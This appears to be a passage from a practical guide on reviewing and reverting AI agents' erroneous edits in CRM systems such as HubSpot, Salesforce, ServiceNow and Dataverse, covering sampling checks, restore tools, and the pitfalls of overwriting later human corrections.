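Many people would say this asks too much of a change history, which exists to help someone investigate a problem after it comes to light. Health record histories are largely used this way. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* points out that casual users don't see the audit trail, while lawyers can use it in malpractice cases. The UK medicines regulator, MHRA (2019), advises using a risk assessment to decide whether a clinical trial's audit trail needs review, and says its inspectors don't expect a generic procedure.

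People seem to read records better when they know what they are looking for. *SecondChance* (2026) tests how well agents recover from errors. Two of its authors separately read ten conversations in which the error was already marked, along with the tool calls and the agent's rules. They answered six questions about each conversation, including whether the wrong fields held correct values at the end, and agreed on all 60 answers. They were experts on their own test and read only ten cases, but their results differ greatly from those of people who had to find the error themselves.

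If nobody reads the entries until there is a problem, the first person to notice Northfield's wrong amount will probably be the customer, when the invoice arrives. *Addressing researcher fraud* argues that in research, too, an audit at the end usually comes too late to correct procedures, so teams need checks during the work. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, independent checking in only four, and a means of recovery in two. They argue that a log can become a substitute for accountability if it leaves users to find the errors when it is too late to intervene.

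The evidence supports investigation over line-by-line reading, but not leaving the history unopened until someone complains. Clinical trials suggest that selective checking can work. In the study that produced the 758 treatment findings, monitoring adapted to each trial's risks was no worse than extensive visits to every site. *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles* describes a 2019 study of six trials and 137,008 data values, in which checking only selected data missed some errors, but none that would have changed a trial's outcome. Both studies concerned checks against source documents and trial rules. A company can tolerate fewer misses than a trial can, because a wrong price on one deal matters to that customer even if it hardly changes the sales team's total.

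A targeted check would cover the amounts on all 40 opportunities, because customers pay those amounts. The manager should take each figure from the call notes before looking at the agent's, since people who see the agent's figure first tend to find it reasonable. At two minutes each, this takes 80 minutes. Rules can screen the other 200 changes, and the manager can compare a random sample of 20 of them with the notes.

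If 20 of those 200 changes are wrong, a sample of 20 has about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one. If only two are wrong, the chance falls to 19 per cent. A sample with no errors is therefore good evidence against a widespread fault, such as an agent that misreads dates, but weak evidence against a single mix-up between two customers. One wrong value in the sample is enough reason to check that field on all 40 records.

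## Putting back the old values

If the sales manager compares Northfield's amount with the call notes and finds that 52,000 belongs to another customer, the manager can type 48,000 into the field and save. The CRM handles this as an ordinary edit, so it should add a history entry for the change from 52,000 to 48,000 and leave the agent's entry in place. Anyone who investigates the invoice can then still see when the record held the wrong amount.

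The manager can retype the old value of one field, but will want a tool that writes the old values back when dozens of records need fixing. Many record systems don't have one.

### Why a history doesn't come with an undo

A history entry contains the old value, but a person or program still has to write it back to the record. Some vendors have built this step into the history itself. According to Quickbase's *Manage data changes in audit logs*, users of Quickbase, a product for building business databases, can tick fields in an app's audit log and click "Restore previous values". Marketo, Adobe's marketing software, had no equivalent when *How to revert Data Value Changes* (KCS_Integration, 2018) advised customers to extract the old values through the API.

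An undo is also harder to build than a list of changes. The old value may no longer be valid, for instance if a deal's previous owner has left the company or an administrator has removed its previous stage from the menu. Somebody may also have changed the field again since the agent did.

### What HubSpot will restore

HubSpot has three restore features, which cover different kinds of edit:

| What made the edit | Undo link just after the edit | Restore in the history panel | Restore tool |
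|---|---|---|---|
| A person working in HubSpot | Yes, on certain screens | Yes | Yes |
| An import | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| A workflow | No | Yes | Yes |
| A connected app | No | Not listed | Yes |
| A custom agent built in HubSpot | Not mentioned | Not listed | Not listed |

The first column of answers comes from HubSpot's *Undo property value changes*, and the second from the September 2026 page on property history. The third comes from HubSpot's *Restore CRM changes*, updated on 13 October 2026. Its opening mentions only workflows, imports and manual edits, but its instructions include Integration in the menu of sources. The August version had the same menu.

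HubSpot gives custom agents' edits their own label, but none of the three features lists them. An agent from another supplier probably counts as an integration, so the restore tool may cover it. Before relying on any of these features, an administrator should try restoring a spare deal that the agent has edited.

HubSpot's restore tool requires Super Admin permission, the highest level, and can go back 14 days. The administrator chooses a source, the types of record and a time, such as 10:04 for a run that began at 10:05. HubSpot prepares a preview showing each property's current and last known value. The administrator ticks the records to restore and types the number of changes to confirm. For manual edits, the tool can also limit the restore to certain properties or one user. It doesn't offer those filters for a connected app, so if only the amounts are wrong, the administrator has to pick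 them out of the preview.

Fourteen days is short. In the invented sample of 100 corrections used earlier to set retention periods, 40 errors surfaced after the first week and 18 after the first month, so the tool would have been too late for between 18 and 40 of the 100.

### When someone has already corrected the value

Take an opportunity worth 50,000. At 10:08 the agent drops a zero and saves 5,000. A colleague notices, phones the customer, learns that the price has gone up, and enters 52,000. That afternoon an administrator, who knows only that the run went wrong, restores all its amounts to their values at 10:04:

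| Time | Actor | Old amount | New amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:08 | Agent | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 11:30 | Colleague | 5,000 | 52,000 |
| 15:00 | Administrator | 52,000 | 50,000 |

The restore has replaced a correct amount with an outdated one. This error is harder to spot than the first, because 50,000 looks reasonable for this customer and 5,000 didn't.

The administrator can prevent this by restoring a field only if it still contains the value the agent wrote. Here the agent wrote 5,000 and the field now contains 52,000, so the restore should skip it and leave any further decision to a person. To apply this check to many records, the administrator needs three values for each field: the one before the run, the one the agent wrote and the current one. The restore should include only the rows where the last two match.

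HubSpot's preview may not show all three values. A row with a current value of 52,000 and a last known value of 50,000 doesn't show that the agent wrote 5,000, so the administrator should keep the list of the agent's edits open beside it. HubSpot also keeps a prepared restore available for up to 14 days but doesn't say whether it refreshes the values in that time, so preparing a new preview is safer than using one from last week.

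The comparison has to happen just before the write. If the administrator checks the values at 14:00 and restores them at 15:00, the restore will overwrite any correction a colleague made in between. Numbers and dates also need the same format on both sides, or a text comparison will treat 5,000 and 5000.00 as different values, and a field that should be restored will be skipped.

A match doesn't prove that the agent's value is wrong or that the old one is right. The colleague might have phoned the customer and confirmed that the order had shrunk to 5,000, and the call would leave no history entry. If the price had risen to 52,000 but nobody had entered it yet, the check would let the restore write 50,000. For amounts that customers pay, somebody should look up the correct figure instead of assuming it is the previous one.

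### Restoring from a HubSpot export

HubSpot also documents a manual route, which doesn't depend on the change source and has no 14-day limit:

1. Export the history of the property, for example Amount.
2. In the column of most recent values, filter by the date of the wrong change.
3. Copy the record IDs and the next column, which contains the previous values, into a new file.
4. Import that file.

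This works only if the old value has survived the revision cap.

Following these steps literally can restore the agent's mistake. For the opportunity above, the exported values before the administrator's restore are 52,000, 5,000 and 50,000, from newest to oldest. The colleague made the correction on the same day as the agent's edit, so the filter keeps the record. The import then replaces the correct amount with the 5,000 in the next column.

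The administrator can avoid this by including the source information in the export and keeping only the records where the newest value came from the agent's run. If the agent's value is in a later column, somebody has changed the field since. If the agent wrote to the same field twice, the next column may contain its first attempt, so the administrator should keep moving right to the first value from before the run. The import file should contain that value and the record ID. As with the restore tool, somebody could correct an amount while the administrator prepares the file, so it is worth taking a few extra minutes to run a fresh export immediately before the import.

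### Salesforce, ServiceNow and Dataverse

Salesforce's standard field history can't restore a field to its old value, according to *Advance Field-History Tracker*, Appohm's guide to a competing app. Appohm sells that app, and its guide is wrong or out of date about which fields Salesforce can track, but Salesforce's descriptions of field history don't mention a restore function either. An administrator can query the old values and import them, with the same check as in HubSpot.

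Salesforce sells data restoration separately. Its *Data Backup & Recovery Solutions* describes a product that makes daily backups, compares any two of them and restores selected data. Customers can also take a backup immediately before a mass update, which is useful for agent runs. A backup can contain the Description field's old text, which the field history doesn't keep.

Comparing two backups can still miss the agent's value. Own's *Working with the Restore Application to Recover Data*, a guide to the product under its former name, asks the user to choose one backup labelled CORRECT and one labelled DAMAGED. If the company backs up at midnight, the value in the example is 50,000 in the CORRECT backup and the colleague's 52,000 in the DAMAGED one. Neither contains the agent's 5,000. The comparison would show the colleague's correction as damage to repair, and the user would have to filter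 it out before restoring.

ServiceNow's *Roll back and delete recovery* lists upgrades, plugin activations, deletions and certain scripts as changes that the rollback feature can reverse, but it does not list ordinary field edits. If an agent deletes a ticket, an administrator generally has seven days to recover it. To revert a field, a developer can write a script that uses the interface described in ServiceNow's *HistoryWalker* to rebuild an earlier version of the record from the audit data. The script then copies the old values into the current record and saves it.

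*How to Get Previous Field Value Outside a Business Rule in ServiceNow* (Thombare, 2026), a ServiceNow developer's blog post, includes a sample script of this kind. The script goes back one update, whoever made it, so in the example it would replace the colleague's 52,000 with the agent's 5,000. It also relies on the record's update count, which ServiceNow describes as unreliable, and switches off access checks with a method that isn't in ServiceNow's list. Anyone who adapts the script should add the check on the current value and try it on a test record.

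According to ServiceNow's *Use the Script Execution History module to roll back a Scripts-Background execution*, an administrator can undo a repair made with a background script, but only if someone ticked "Record for Rollback?" before running it. The rollback skips any record that another activity has since modified. This resembles the check above but applies to the whole record, so a colleague who fixed a typo in a ticket's description could prevent the rollback from reverting the ticket's priority.

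Microsoft presents the Dataverse audit log as a source of information for reconstructing a record, so a person or a program has to write the old values back. Dataverse cuts off long values in the log, so copying an old Description from there could delete the end of it from the record. Microsoft's *Retrieve the history of audited data changes* lists removing a link between records as its own kind of event, and if an agent detached a contact from an account, restoring the contact's fields won't necessarily reattach it.

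Other companies sell rollback products for agents. Rubrik, a data security company, introduced Agent Rewind in August 2025, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Rubrik Hits 'Undo' on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025). The description of what it can undo comes from Rubrik. A buyer can test such a product by having an agent write 5,000 in a field, correcting it by hand to 52,000, and then asking for a rollback.

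### What restoring a value cannot reverse

The opportunity showed 5,000 for 82 minutes. In that time, a workflow could have emailed the customer a quote for 5,000. If the company requires a director's approval only for deals above 10,000, the deal could also have gone ahead without that approval. Correcting the amount doesn't withdraw the quote or obtain the missing approval, so somebody would still have to contact the customer and send the deal to the director.

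HR errors can take longer to correct. If payroll runs while an employee's salary is wrong, restoring the old salary fixes the next payment but not the one already made. The company then has to recover the overpayment or make up the shortfall, and tell the employee why.

A wrong value can also spread to other records. *Roll back for business rules*, a 2023 question by B Siva Teja on ServiceNow's forum, describes a rule that updated records in one table whenever a record with the same ID changed in another. When someone updated a record with a blank ID, the rule changed more than 1,000 other records with blank IDs. The reply was that nobody could revert the change automatically, and that the customer should correct the records individually by hand if the table had an audit history. Restoring the first record would not have corrected the others, and might have made the rule run again.

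HubSpot's *Restore workflow CRM property changes* explains how a Super Admin on an Enterprise subscription can undo the changes that one workflow made during a chosen period within the last 14 days. If an agent's edit to a deal caused a workflow to change several contacts, the administrator could restore the contacts this way and correct the deal separately.

### Automations that run again

Because a restore is a new edit, it can set off the same automations as the wrong value did. For example, the flow that clears Discount Approved whenever a deal's amount changes will clear it again if an administrator restores the approval before the amount. Restoring the amount first avoids that, but if another flow emails the customer whenever the price changes, the customer will get a second email.

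Some backup products can disable Salesforce automation during a restore. According to *Salesforce workload*, Keepit's product disables rules that send automatic replies or escalate cases, and it disables triggers where Salesforce allows. It can't disable flows and triggers that came with installed packages, so Keepit advises customers to turn those off themselves if they could affect the restore. Veeam's *Step 6. Configure Additional Restore Settings* describes options for deactivating automation that would block a restore. By default, Veeam's product restores only deleted records, so it won't correct a wrong amount in an existing record unless someone changes that setting.

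Disabling a trigger also stops it from responding to colleagues' edits, and a new support case could miss the rule that assigns it to someone. A large restore is therefore best done in a quiet hour. HubSpot's restore pages have no information on whether its workflows react to restored values. In any of these systems, the administrator can restore one record first, wait a few minutes, and check its history and any outgoing messages before restoring the rest. The agent should also be off, because one that runs hourly from the same call notes may write 5,000 again.

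If an edit could have irreversible consequences, a company can hold the new value until a person has seen it. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) describes a cleaning company whose agent reads job-completion forms and decides whether to update an existing record or add a new one. A wrong decision could overwrite a good record and affect what the company pays out. A second agent now collects new records in a temporary store and checks for duplicates and signs of overwriting. An employee who receives a warning can undo the mistake.
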